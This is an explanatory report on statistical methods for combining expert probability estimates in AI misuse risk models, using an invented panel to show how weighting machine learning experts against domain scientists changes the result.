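# Combining AI risk estimates when machine learning experts and domain scientists disagree

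## How one question can get two groups of answers

Quantitative risk models of AI misuse estimate the harm that people could do with the help of an AI system, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Hardly any data exist on such events, so modellers ask panels of experts for many of the probabilities. These panels can draw on machine learning experts, who know how AI systems behave, and domain scientists, who know the field where the harm would occur, such as virology, biosecurity or network security. The answers may be close together within each profession but far apart between the two, a pattern called a disciplinary split in this report. The model's estimate then depends, sometimes very heavily, on how the modeller combines the answers.

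### A chain of steps

AI companies mostly manage misuse through capability thresholds. They test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these thresholds measure only a source of risk. A high score on a hacking exercise does not show who would use the model, against whom, or what damage they would do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and calls for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it does not define those methods.

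Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, start from a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. They then calculate risk by multiplying how often attackers try, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes.

The middle term takes most of the work, because an attack is a chain of events that must all come off. A step is one event in that chain, with its own conditional probability, meaning the probability that it succeeds given that the earlier steps did. For a chain of n steps:

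P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the earlier steps)

Multiplying the probabilities this way does not require the steps to be independent. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that each probability already assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so the product is exact. But an expert may forget that condition when estimating a step. An attacker who has reached the fourth step is no longer average, so the probability for that step should be higher than it would be for an average attacker.

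Real chains have many steps, so small disagreements at each one can multiply into a large disagreement overall. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Their model of ransomware against a small business has ten factors to estimate, including quantities such as the number of attackers as well as the steps themselves. The biological chain that Anterola and colleagues use has six stages, from planning to evading detection. If one group's estimate is 1.5 times the other's at each of ten steps, their overall figures differ by a factor of nearly 58.

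Most of these models compare a world without AI help (the baseline) to a world with it. Uplift is the change in an attacker's chance of success, or in the scale of attacks, due to access to an AI system. Its effect on overall risk depends heavily on which step in the chain it improves. If attackers already plan successfully half the time, perfect advice on planning can at most double the probability of the whole chain, so a one-in-a-million chance would rise to two in a million, which is still very small. Anterola and colleagues make a version of this argument about biology, where the early barriers are largely informational and several later ones are physical or depend on laboratory skill. They also warn that biological design tools and laboratory automation are weakening those later barriers, so the argument will become less reassuring over time.

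### Why the numbers come from people

Murray and colleagues could estimate cyberattacks without AI help from incident reports, government statistics and security vendors' data. These records are patchy because attackers say little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. The researchers had nothing comparable for uplift, since no data connect a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with an attacker's real-world success rate.

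Biology lacks even a baseline, because the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero. Anterola and colleagues call the resulting stage probabilities "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning informed starting beliefs that have not yet been updated with observed outcomes.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from experts. In SaferAI's version, each expert first works alone and gives four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their estimates with each other and with superforecasters (generalists with a tested record of accurate forecasts), who press them on their reasons. Afterwards each expert answers again. This is a lot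 of work, because the ransomware scenario alone has ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which makes fifty sets of estimates in each of the two rounds.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Experts are typically asked questions such as how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could develop a given type of malware, if a certain programming task is the hardest the system can solve. To answer, they have to infer from the solved task what else the system could probably do, which is a judgement about AI. They also have to infer from the system's abilities what the criminals would still lack, which is a judgement about malware, defences and criminals. Murray and colleagues therefore look for people with expertise in both AI and the field at risk.

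The two inferences differ more in biology. Whether a chatbot's advice is enough for a beginner depends partly on the advice and partly on tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by practice and that written protocols leave out. A virologist who has trained students knows where beginners fail but may have little idea how well a current AI system would diagnose a failure that a beginner described to it. A machine learning expert probably has a good idea of that but no idea how many failures a beginner can take before giving up.

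Few people know both machine learning and the domain where a risk arises. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts whose participants said that domain experts are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development well enough to give meaningful estimates are scarcer still. Murray and colleagues suspect that the shortage is worse in biology than in cybersecurity, because cybersecurity is at least a neighboring field to AI. These are the impressions of people who try to recruit such panels, and neither paper gives a count. The closest figure is from the ransomware study, for which Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. The low number is probably due as much to the workload as to any scarcity of experts.

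The shortage may ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect a working understanding of AI to spread among specialists. But the biological panels that Anterola and colleagues want would need biosecurity experts, people who know biological weapons, and biodefence practitioners, in addition to any machine learning researchers.

A modeller who can't find enough people who know both machine learning and the relevant science will have to use experts who know only one, and each of them must guess about the other. If experts in the same profession make similar guesses, the answers will form two clusters.

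### An invented panel

The following example is invented, and none of its numbers comes from a real panel. It has two steps:

- Step 1: an AI system gives an attacker usable guidance.
- Step 2: the attacker, so guided, succeeds.

Suppose twelve experts each estimate the probabilities of two steps. Each of the four machine learning experts puts step 1 at 0.5 and step 2 at 0.4, which makes 20% overall. Each of the eight domain scientists puts both steps at 0.1, which makes 1% overall. Real experts would also disagree within their groups, but the example leaves that out to show only the split between the groups.

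The groups' estimates differ by a factor of five on the first step and four on the second, so their results differ by a factor of twenty. Each group also made an estimate that depends on the other's field. The machine learning experts' 0.4 for step 2 is a claim about laboratories or networks, which they don't work on, and the domain scientists' 0.1 for step 1 is largely a claim about AI.

### Three rules and five results

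The problem of combining several probabilities into one is much older than AI risk modelling. The 2021 paper *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* opens with a meteorologist who must advise the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane. The meteorologist's models put the probability of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%.

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to one. With equal weights, the meteorologist gets 35%.

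The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. For a yes-or-no event, it is easiest to work in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The modeller raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results to get the pooled odds. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an equivalent method, taking the ordinary average of the experts' log-odds. The meteorologist gets 31%.

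The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of answers. Here it is 25%.

A governor might do the same thing on hearing 35%, 31% or 25%. The pooling rules diverge when answers differ by orders of magnitude and some are near zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.5. Their logarithmic pool is about 0.03, and their arithmetic average is 0.25.

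Weights are a separate choice from the rule. The modeller can count every person equally, at one twelfth each, or count the two disciplines equally, at one half each, in which case a machine learning expert has one eighth of the influence and a domain scientist one sixteenth. For the invented panel, the twelve overall answers then yield these figures:

| Rule | What counts equally | Overall probability |
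|---|---|---|
| Median | Each person | 1% |
| Logarithmic pool | Each person | 2.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | Each discipline | 4.8% |
| Linear pool | Each person | 7.3% |
| Linear pool | Each discipline | 10.5% |

With equal weight per person, the linear pool gives a probability of (4 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.01) / 12 = 0.073. With equal weight per discipline, it gives (0.20 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.105. For the logarithmic pool, equal weight per person gives odds of 0.25^(1/3) × 0.0101^(2/3) = 0.029, and the probability also rounds to 0.029. Equal weight per discipline gives odds of √(0.25 × 0.0101) = 0.050, or a probability of 0.048.

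The result rises tenfold from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even though no panelist's answer changes. Except for the median, none of the figures in the table matches any panelist's estimate. The median matches one only because it equals the larger group's estimate of 1%, and it would stay at 1% even if the four machine learning experts raised their estimate from 20% to 99%.

If the eight domain scientists lowered their overall answer from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool per person would fall from 7.3% to 6.7%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 2.9% to 0.6%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) states that linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling favours regions of consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If a single expert with any weight answered exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would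 be zero whatever the others answered.

A rule for combining experts' estimates can be proved correct only under assumptions about how their evidence is related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists situations in which an equal-weight average of two experts' log-odds is exactly correct, including when both reports repeat the same evidence and when they come from two samples of equal size. A virologist and a machine learning researcher fit neither description well, because they have seen different things and neither has a sample of attacks to count.

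The combined estimate also depends on whether the steps are multiplied before or after pooling. The table multiplies the two steps within each expert's answers and then pools the results, which gives 7.3% with a linear pool. Averaging each step across the twelve people first gives 0.233 for step 1 and 0.2 for step 2, which multiply to 4.7%. This method in effect pairs some machine learning experts' step 1 estimates with domain scientists' step 2 estimates, a combination that nobody on the panel believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their simulations by drawing all of a scenario's factors from one expert at a time.

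### Four positions

There are four main views on what a modeller should do with a panel like this one. The simplest is to give every expert the same weight, which gives the larger group more influence. Another is to set a discipline weight, which fixes each profession's total share of influence regardless of how many of its members are on the panel. Some would treat the groups as rival models, because they think the groups disagree about how the harm comes about and not only about the number. Others would report 20% and 1% side by side, with the reasons for each, instead of combining them.

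How much the choice matters in practice depends on whether real panels ever split as cleanly as the invented one. After the four positions, this report examines the evidence on that question, including SaferAI's expert panels and three professions' forecasts of a laboratory trial.

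## Giving every expert the same weight

SaferAI's elicitation studies have given every expert the same weight. In a pilot reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI system of a given ability, and took the plain mean of the answers.

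For the later ransomware study, Murray and colleagues pooled whole distributions. They fitted a curve to each expert's best guess and range, then ran a simulation that picked one of the nine experts at random for each run, with equal chances. Over many runs, this amounts to an equal-weight linear pool. They didn't average the best guesses directly because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and an average of most likely values across experts and steps has no clear meaning. SaferAI also has a language model play five cybersecurity experts, and Murray and colleagues use a simple mean again for those estimates.

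The field has not agreed on these choices. Jackson and colleagues list combining test results, incident records and expert judgement as an open problem.

### The case for counting heads

Defenders of equal weights first question who would set any others. A modeller who wants a virologist to count for twice as much as a machine learning researcher needs a reason, and there are no past AI-enabled attacks to test their estimates against. The modeller may also have a stake in the result, for example if they work for the company whose product is being assessed. On the invented panel, somebody who chose the weights after seeing the answers could get any figure from 1% to 20%. Equal weights prevent this if the modeller also commits to a pooling rule in advance. Unequal weights can be fixed in advance too, but then somebody has to justify them to the profession that got less weight.

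Equal weights also fit the usual reasons for having a panel. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) say that several experts together should come closer to the view of the whole field, and that one person's biases will matter less. They also discuss problems, such as a security system that has never failed, where hardly any data will arrive to correct the experts' starting view. AI-enabled attacks are mostly like that, so if pooling distorts the estimate, later data probably won't correct it.

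Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed ways of combining expert judgments in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (1999) and concluded that simple rules, such as the equal-weight average, tend to perform well. More complex rules sometimes did better, but they could be sensitive and perform poorly in some cases. One plausible explanation is that complex rules need estimates of each expert's accuracy and of how much their mistakes overlap, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of better weights.

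Part of the good record is just arithmetic. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that lower scores are better. For any panel:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the experts − variance of their answers

Suppose the attack that the invented panel assessed fails. The experts' average squared error is 0.0134 and the variance of their answers is 0.0080, so the linear pool's squared error is the difference, 0.0054. The pool's error can never exceed the experts' average error, and the gap is largest when their answers are furthest apart. Individual experts can still do much better than the pool. Here, the eight domain scientists each had a squared error of 0.0001, less than one-fiftieth of the pool's.

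Later work found that the plain average of probabilities can be underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) studied calibrated forecasters, meaning those for whom events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. They proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* that if two such forecasters give different forecasts, no weighted average of the two is calibrated. The average is underconfident because each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a correction in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%, and this beat several widely used rules.

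The correction may not carry over to rare attacks. The logarithmic pool for the invented panel is 2.9%. Multiplying its log-odds by 1.5, a factor chosen only for illustration, gives 0.5%, which is half the most sceptical panelist's estimate. That could be right if all twelve people had separate grounds for doubt, but it would be badly wrong if the eight domain scientists doubted for the same mistaken reason.

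The evidence therefore supports equal weights as a sensible default, but it comes from questions whose answers could be checked, and mostly from panels that were not known to be divided by profession.

### What each pool does with two clusters

A linear pool gives the right answer for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. If each of the twelve invented panelists is completely sure of their own figure, the pooled distribution has two spikes, with two-thirds of the probability at 1% and one-third at 20%. Its standard deviation is 9 percentage points, all of it due to disagreement between the groups. The mean, 7.3%, falls in the gap between the spikes. If the experts are less certain, the spikes widen into humps, but a gap remains if the humps are narrow enough.

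The ransomware study also had a lopsided result. When Murray and colleagues pooled the estimates of their nine cybersecurity experts, more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean risk. A few high estimates probably pulled up the mean. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1, and whoever gives the largest number can dominate a linear pool of quantities.

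The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' curves together, after raising each to the power of its weight. Two bell-shaped curves with equal weights become a single bell between them, so the two humps disappear. Its centre is at

m = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the experts' central estimates and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. An expert whose curve is half as wide pulls the result four times as hard. The nominal weights are equal, but the more confident expert has more influence.

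Giving more weight to confident experts would make sense if they knew more. Falconer and colleagues report that when people gave ranges meant to hold the truth 95% of the time, as few as 65% of the ranges did. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. That doesn't show they were wrong, since the whole group could be far from the truth, but it's a reason not to treat a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

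Clemen and Winkler's review also covers two desirable properties of pooling rules, and each of these two pools has only one of them.

The result of a linear pool depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a laboratory trial gives a result that is four times as likely if the attack would succeed as if it would fail, and everyone on the panel accepts that. Each expert should multiply their odds by four, which takes the machine learning experts from 20% to 50% and the domain scientists from 1% to 3.9%. The linear pool of these updated estimates is 19.3%. But if the modeller applies the same evidence to the original linear pool of 7.3%, the answer is 24.0%. The logarithmic pool gives 10.5% in either order.

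The logarithmic pool also depends on how the form divides up the possibilities, so a modeller who uses it has to take care with the form's wording. With equal weight per discipline, the logarithmic pool for success against failure was 4.8%. Now suppose the form splits failure into "caught" and "gave up". The machine learning experts give 40% to each, and the domain scientists give 1% to "caught" and 98% to "gave up". Both groups' estimates of success are unchanged, but the logarithmic pool for success rises to 6.1%. The linear pool would stay at 10.5% however many kinds of failure were on the form.

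A more practical advantage of the median is that one extreme answer can't move it far. In the ransomware study, one expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a figure three times lower than it. A mistake like that hardly affects a median, though it does change a mean. But when a panel splits into two tight clusters, the median reflects only the larger one, as it did on the invented panel.

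### Who accepts the invitation

The weakness of counting heads is that somebody has to decide whose heads are in the room. Keep everyone's answers on the invented panel the same, and change only how many of the twelve seats go to each profession:

| Machine learning experts | Domain scientists | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.3% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 5 | 7 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1% |
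| 6 | 6 | 10.5% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 5 | 12.1% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 4 | 13.7% | 7.9% | 20% |

From the top row to the bottom one, the linear pool nearly doubles, the logarithmic pool rises by a factor of 2.8 and the median rises by a factor of 20, even though no one has learned anything new about attacks. Of the three rules, the median is the least affected by a single odd answer but the most affected by a change in the majority.

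When every expert gets the same weight, differences in acceptance rates can skew the result even if nobody rigs the panel. Suppose a modeller invites 24 machine learning experts and 24 domain scientists. If one in six machine learning experts and one in three domain scientists accept, the panel has four machine learning experts and eight domain scientists, so the domain scientists get two-thirds of the weight. If the acceptance rates were reversed, the machine learning experts would get two-thirds. A profession can therefore lose influence because its members are busier, which has nothing to do with what they know.

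SaferAI's pilot illustrates the effect with real answers. The organisers divided the participants into two discussion groups and put people from the same organisation in different groups, so the groups did not correspond to professions. The groups still disagreed. One thought that a system able to solve hard hacking puzzles would help criminals a lot, and the other thought the puzzles had little to do with messy real-world malware work. On the second-hardest of the five tasks, the first group's final answers were 60%, 55% and 60%, and the second group's were both 33%.

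The mean of those five answers is 48.2%, and the logarithmic pool is 48.0%. The two methods give similar results when probabilities are near 50%. The median is 55%. Replacing one optimist on the panel with a sceptic would have lowered the mean to roughly 43% and the median to 33%.

A panel can easily gain or lose one person by accident. For this pilot, Murray and colleagues invited twenty people and eleven accepted. Two couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two more for misreading the question, which left five. Excluding someone amounts to giving them a weight of zero. That was probably the right decision here, but it means that even an equal-weight study involves some judgement about whose answers count.

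### Experts who share their mistakes

There is also a statistical reason not to give eight people from one profession twice the influence of four from another. Averaging helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out, but people who trained on the same material and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which don't cancel.

Suppose the errors of n experts all have variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

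Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each of n experts has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the equally weighted average has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This equals σ²/n when ρ = 0 and σ² when ρ = 1, where the whole group is worth only one expert. In general, the group is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. Clemen and Winkler pointed out in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that this number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many experts join. If ρ is 0.5, four experts are worth 1.6 independent ones, eight are worth 1.8, and a thousand are worth just under 2. A bigger panel drawn from the same two professions in the same proportions would therefore add little.

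If the invented panel has ρ = 0.5 within each profession and no correlation between them, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined estimate are proportional to 1.8 for the domain scientists and 1.6 for the machine learning experts. The domain scientists then get 53% of the total weight, down from 67% when every expert has the same weight, and the machine learning experts get 47%. The linear pool rises from 7.3% to 10.0%, close to the 10.5% produced by weighting the two disciplines equally.

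All of this depends on ρ, which nobody knows. We can't estimate it from the answers alone, since eight people may agree because they share a mistake or because they are all correct. A hierarchical model can estimate how much the professions differ, but not which of them is wrong. Giving every expert the same weight would be best if two experts from different professions were just as likely to share a mistake as two from the same one, but a split between disciplines is evidence against that assumption.

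The elicitation itself can add to the correlation. In the pilot, the three experts whose final answers were counted first gave 40%, 55% and 60% for the second-hardest task. After five minutes of discussion, the expert who had said 40% moved to 55%. Everyone in the pilot also started from the same baseline of 25% for an attacker without AI, which came from professional forecasters in a separate study. Falconer and colleagues describe anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one starts from. If the 25% was wrong, all the answers were probably off in the same direction.

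Simulated experts are an extreme case. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues compared their human panel with five personas played by a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas varied less than the humans did, which the researchers say could reflect real agreement or just a lack of diversity. The simulated estimates also resembled those of the more conservative human experts. If a modeller short of recruits added the five personas to a human panel with equal votes, the effect would probably be similar to giving one sceptical expert five votes.

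### Balancing the panel and publishing the whole distribution

When every expert gets the same weight, the combined estimate depends on how many experts come from each field. Modellers can largely address this by fixing the panel's composition in advance, for instance at six machine learning experts and six domain scientists. They announce the quota, recruit until the seats are full and replace anyone who drops out with someone from the same field. The balance between the fields then doesn't depend on how many people in each accept the invitation.

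But a quota of six and six is a decision to give each profession half the influence, and equal weights were supposed to avoid such decisions. The modeller also has to decide what counts as a profession. Balancing the invented panel gives a linear pool of 10.5% if all the domain scientists count as one profession, but 7.3% if virologists and biosecurity specialists count as two. A quota also has no obvious place for people who know both machine learning and biology, whom SaferAI most wants to recruit. It could even make the panel worse if the modeller has to turn such people away or fill the last seats with weaker candidates.

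Another reply is to publish the full distribution instead of its mean. A reader who sees one hump near 1% and another near 20% won't take 7.3% for a consensus. This is an advantage of the linear pool, and SaferAI preserves it by simulating one expert at a time.

However, the size of each hump still depends on how many experts come from each field. Suppose a regulator asks how likely it is that the chance of a successful attack is above 10%. With four machine learning experts and eight domain scientists, the pooled distribution gives one third, and with the numbers reversed it gives two thirds. The humps also need labels, because readers can't tell from the curve that they belong to different professions. Publishing the curve doesn't answer David Keith's objection, made about surveys of climate experts, that it may make no sense to average the views of people who hold different theories.

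## Giving each discipline its own weight

When every expert counts the same, a profession's influence depends on how many of its members are on the panel. The modeller can remove that dependence by assigning each profession a share of the total weight and dividing it among that profession's members. The shares can be equal, come from a statistical model of the answers, or change from one step to the next according to each profession's expertise.

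### An equal share for each profession

The simplest scheme averages the estimates within each profession, then averages the results across professions. On the invented panel, this gives 10.5% with a linear pool and 4.8% with a logarithmic one. The linear result stays at 10.5% whether the panel has four machine learning experts and eight domain scientists or the reverse. If every expert instead gets equal weight, the linear result is 7.3% for the first panel and 13.7% for the second.

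Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, give a reason to weight each discipline separately. Most panels contain subgroups whose members have similar experience and reason in similar ways, and a modeller may not want one subgroup to dominate just because it has more members on the panel.

The drawback is that each person in a small group gets a lot of influence. Suppose only one machine learning expert agrees to take part, alongside eleven domain scientists whose estimates average 1%. That expert gets half the total weight, eleven times as much as any of the others. If the expert misreads the question and answers 60% instead of 20%, the linear pool rises from 10.5% to 30.5%. With equal weight per person, it would rise only from 2.6% to 5.9%.

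Equal shares also give each profession the same weight on every question, which is hard to defend for a step that consists entirely of laboratory work.

### Shares that depend on how much colleagues agree

Experts in the same discipline share some of their knowledge but not all of it, so giving each discipline equal weight and giving each expert equal weight are both unlikely to be exactly right. Analysts can use a hierarchical model to estimate how much knowledge the experts share.

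In models of this kind, a decision maker writes down a prior, meaning what they believe before hearing the panel. They then treat the experts' answers as observations and update the prior with Bayes' theorem. The result is what that person should believe after hearing everyone, whereas a linear pool doesn't represent any particular person's beliefs.

Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, built an early model with several levels of variation. They applied it to how mice respond to doses of the bacterium Listeria and how long PhD students at one school take to submit their theses. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, pointed out that this model did not work out which experts belong together or correct for known faults such as overconfidence, and built one that does both.

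These models estimate quantities. A risk model also needs the probabilities of single events, such as a particular attack succeeding, and Wilson and colleagues extended the approach to cover these. They know of no earlier hierarchical model that reconciles experts' probabilities in this way, although *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) used a hierarchical model to combine forecasts of geopolitical events.

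Call an expert's stated probability x, the value their group is centred on g, and the overall value p. Wilson and colleagues assume that

x ~ Beta(n_W × g, n_W × (1 − g))

g ~ Beta(n_B × p, n_B × (1 − p))

where "~" means "is a random draw from". A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which makes it suitable for probabilities that are themselves uncertain. The first line scatters experts around their group's value, and the second scatters groups around the overall value. The decision maker's prior for p could be flat from 0 to 1 if they have no view. The combined estimate is the average of p after updating on all the answers.

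The within-group parameter n_W controls how closely experts in the same group agree. The variance of x around g is g(1 − g)/(n_W + 1), so a larger n_W means closer agreement. If a group is centred on 0.41 and n_W is 10, its experts typically differ from 0.41 by about 15 percentage points. If n_W is 100, they differ by about 5. The between-group parameter n_B likewise controls how closely the groups cluster around p. The decision maker gives each parameter a prior, which the experts' answers can shift.

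Together, the two parameters imply a correlation between colleagues. For a given p, the correlation between two experts in the same group works out as

ρ = (n_W + 1) / (n_W + 1 + n_B)

When n_B is very large, the groups hardly differ, ρ is close to 0, and the best weights are close to equal for each expert. When n_W is very large, experts in the same profession give nearly identical estimates, ρ is close to 1, and the best weights are close to an equal share for each profession. With both at 10, ρ is 0.52, almost the same as the 0.5 that gave 10.0% for the invented panel.

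### The pump

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the model with a question about whether a pump in a water pumping station will fail in a flash flood. The question comes from a British project on how flooding affects energy, water and telecoms networks. The probabilities are synthetic but based on a real elicitation. The researchers sorted the ten experts into two groups by the reasons they gave, not by profession.

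Eight experts gave answers from 0.33 to 0.49, with an average of 0.41. The other two gave 0.09 and 0.11. The possible summaries are:

| Method | Probability that the pump fails |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each expert | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.30 |
| Equal share for each group | 0.26 |

The researchers say the estimate drops from 0.35 to 0.30 because correlation within groups makes the two groups' weights more equal. That seems right but incomplete. Their priors put n_W and n_B at around 10, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and weights based on that correlation would give about 0.28. The difference between 0.28 and 0.30 probably comes from the decision maker's prior and the shape of the beta curves, since a flat prior has a mean of 0.5 and pulls the estimate upwards.

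Wilson and colleagues also varied the priors, using prior means from 0.05 to 0.5 for the decision maker and prior values of n_W and n_B from about 1 to 100. The combined probability stayed close to the decision maker's prior mean when n_W and n_B were small, but the prior mean had little effect when they were large.

The settings matter even more for rare events. The eight domain scientists all put the chance of a successful attack at 1%. If n_W is 10, the group value that best fits their answers is about 4%, because a beta curve with a small mean and a small n_W piles up near zero and has a long tail, so most draws fall well below the mean. If n_W is 100, the best fit is about 1.5%, but the published prior would keep n_W from going far above 10, even with eight identical answers. A rough calculation with both parameters fixed at 10 and a flat prior gives around 15% for the invented panel,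 compared with 10.5% from equal shares. The same calculation for the pump gives a result close to the published 0.30, so the higher figure for the panel probably isn't caused by the method of calculation.

A modeller could fix this with priors suited to small probabilities, but they would have to notice the problem first. The pump example doesn't reveal it, because neither group's answers are close to 1%.

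### Tests on questions with known answers

The pump example has no outcome to check the model against, so Wilson and colleagues did that check with their version for quantities, in which each expert gives a median and a range. This version applies the same two levels to the medians and to the distance from the median to each end of the range.

They ran it on a 2004 study of erosion inside embankment dams. The panel consisted of seven engineering consultants, two working engineers from utilities and two academics, and the researchers grouped them by those professions. The study included eleven calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already knew. Wilson and colleagues scored each method by the average logarithm of the height of its curve at the true value, so a higher score is better:

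| Method | Log score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical model, grouped by profession | −0.68 |
| Equal weight for each expert | −1.70 |
| Best single expert (an academic) | −2.78 |
| Worst single expert (a consultant) | −8.14 |

If these are natural logarithms, the model's curve was typically about 2.8 times as high at the true value as the equal-weight curve.

This is one of the few tests in which researchers grouped real experts by profession and could check the answers, but it doesn't show that the grouping helped. All eleven experts gave ranges that were too narrow. The model's ranges were much wider, which alone would have improved its score. The researchers didn't test the model without the grouping, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

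The larger test suggests that they may not have contributed much. Wilson and colleagues applied the model to 45 past studies from a database at Delft University of Technology, which covers fields from nuclear power and aerospace to banking and volcanoes. This time they used no grouping at all. They estimated the probability that the model's average log score was really higher than that of each alternative:

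| Alternative | Probability that the model scores higher |
|---|---|
| A single expert picked at random | 0.9999 |
| Equal weight for each expert | 0.9990 |
| Weights earned on calibration questions | 0.6607 |

The researchers see these results as conservative, because sorting the experts into groups might have improved the model further. That is possible, but the results show that the model can beat equal weights without knowing anyone's discipline. Its lead over weights based on performance on calibration questions is weak evidence at best.

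Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, compared his grouped model with performance weights on more than twenty studies. His model was statistically more accurate, meaning that the true values were more consistent with its distributions, but those distributions were less informative, which fits the dam study. These models seem to do well largely because they admit more uncertainty than the experts do. That is useful in a risk estimate, but it doesn't settle how much weight a virologist should get relative to a machine learning researcher.

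### Two professions are very few

The weight the model should give the larger profession depends on how much professions typically differ. A panel of machine learning experts and domain scientists provides only one difference from which to estimate this.

If group values follow a bell curve and the modeller observes two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the curve's true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the standard deviation of those two values. On the invented panel, the groups' values are 20% and 1%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the interval starts at 6 points and ends far above any standard deviation possible for probabilities. With three groups, the interval would still be very wide, from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed standard deviation.

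So with two groups, n_B stays close to the value the decision maker's prior gave it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They interpret the combined distribution as an estimate of what the whole population of experts believes, and say the decision maker's prior has more influence when there are few experts.

In the equations, n_W and n_B are not tied to any one question, so a modeller with two professions could estimate them from every probability in a scenario at once. This would help if machine learning experts were more worried than domain scientists on some questions and less worried on others. But the equations treat each group's distance from the overall value as an independent draw for each question. If machine learning experts are more worried on all the questions, a modeller with fifty questions can measure the gap between the professions very well but still can't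 tell which profession is closer to the truth.

Someone therefore has to choose. Hartley and French describe two situations. In some studies, a real decision maker is close enough to the work to supply a prior, and the model shows how far the panel's judgments should change that person's view. In many others, no decision maker is that close, and the aim is to find what a rational scientist would believe after hearing the experts, so the prior should influence the result as little as possible. When an AI company is deciding whether to release a system, a regulator or another outside body should supply the prior, since the company has a stake in the answer.

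Simple shares raise the same question, but with them the modeller can at least show how much the choice matters. If machine learning experts have a total share of w, the linear pool for the invented panel is 1% + 19% × w, so each ten-point increase in w adds 1.9 percentage points to the estimate. A reader who disagrees with the published share can calculate the estimate with their own. A modeller could also base the shares on how well each profession answers calibration questions, if suitable ones exist.

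### Who belongs to which profession

When each discipline has its own weight, the pooled estimate depends on how experts are classified, which it would not if every person had equal weight. Suppose one of the eight domain scientists on the invented panel is a computational biologist, who builds machine learning models of proteins and estimates 1% like the other seven. Counting this person as a machine learning expert lowers that group's average from 20% to 16.2%, and the linear pool with equal shares from 10.5% to 8.6%. Suppose instead that one of the four machine learning experts, who estimates 20%, is counted as a domain scientist because they work at a biosecurity institute. The linear pool then rises from 10.5% to 11.6%.

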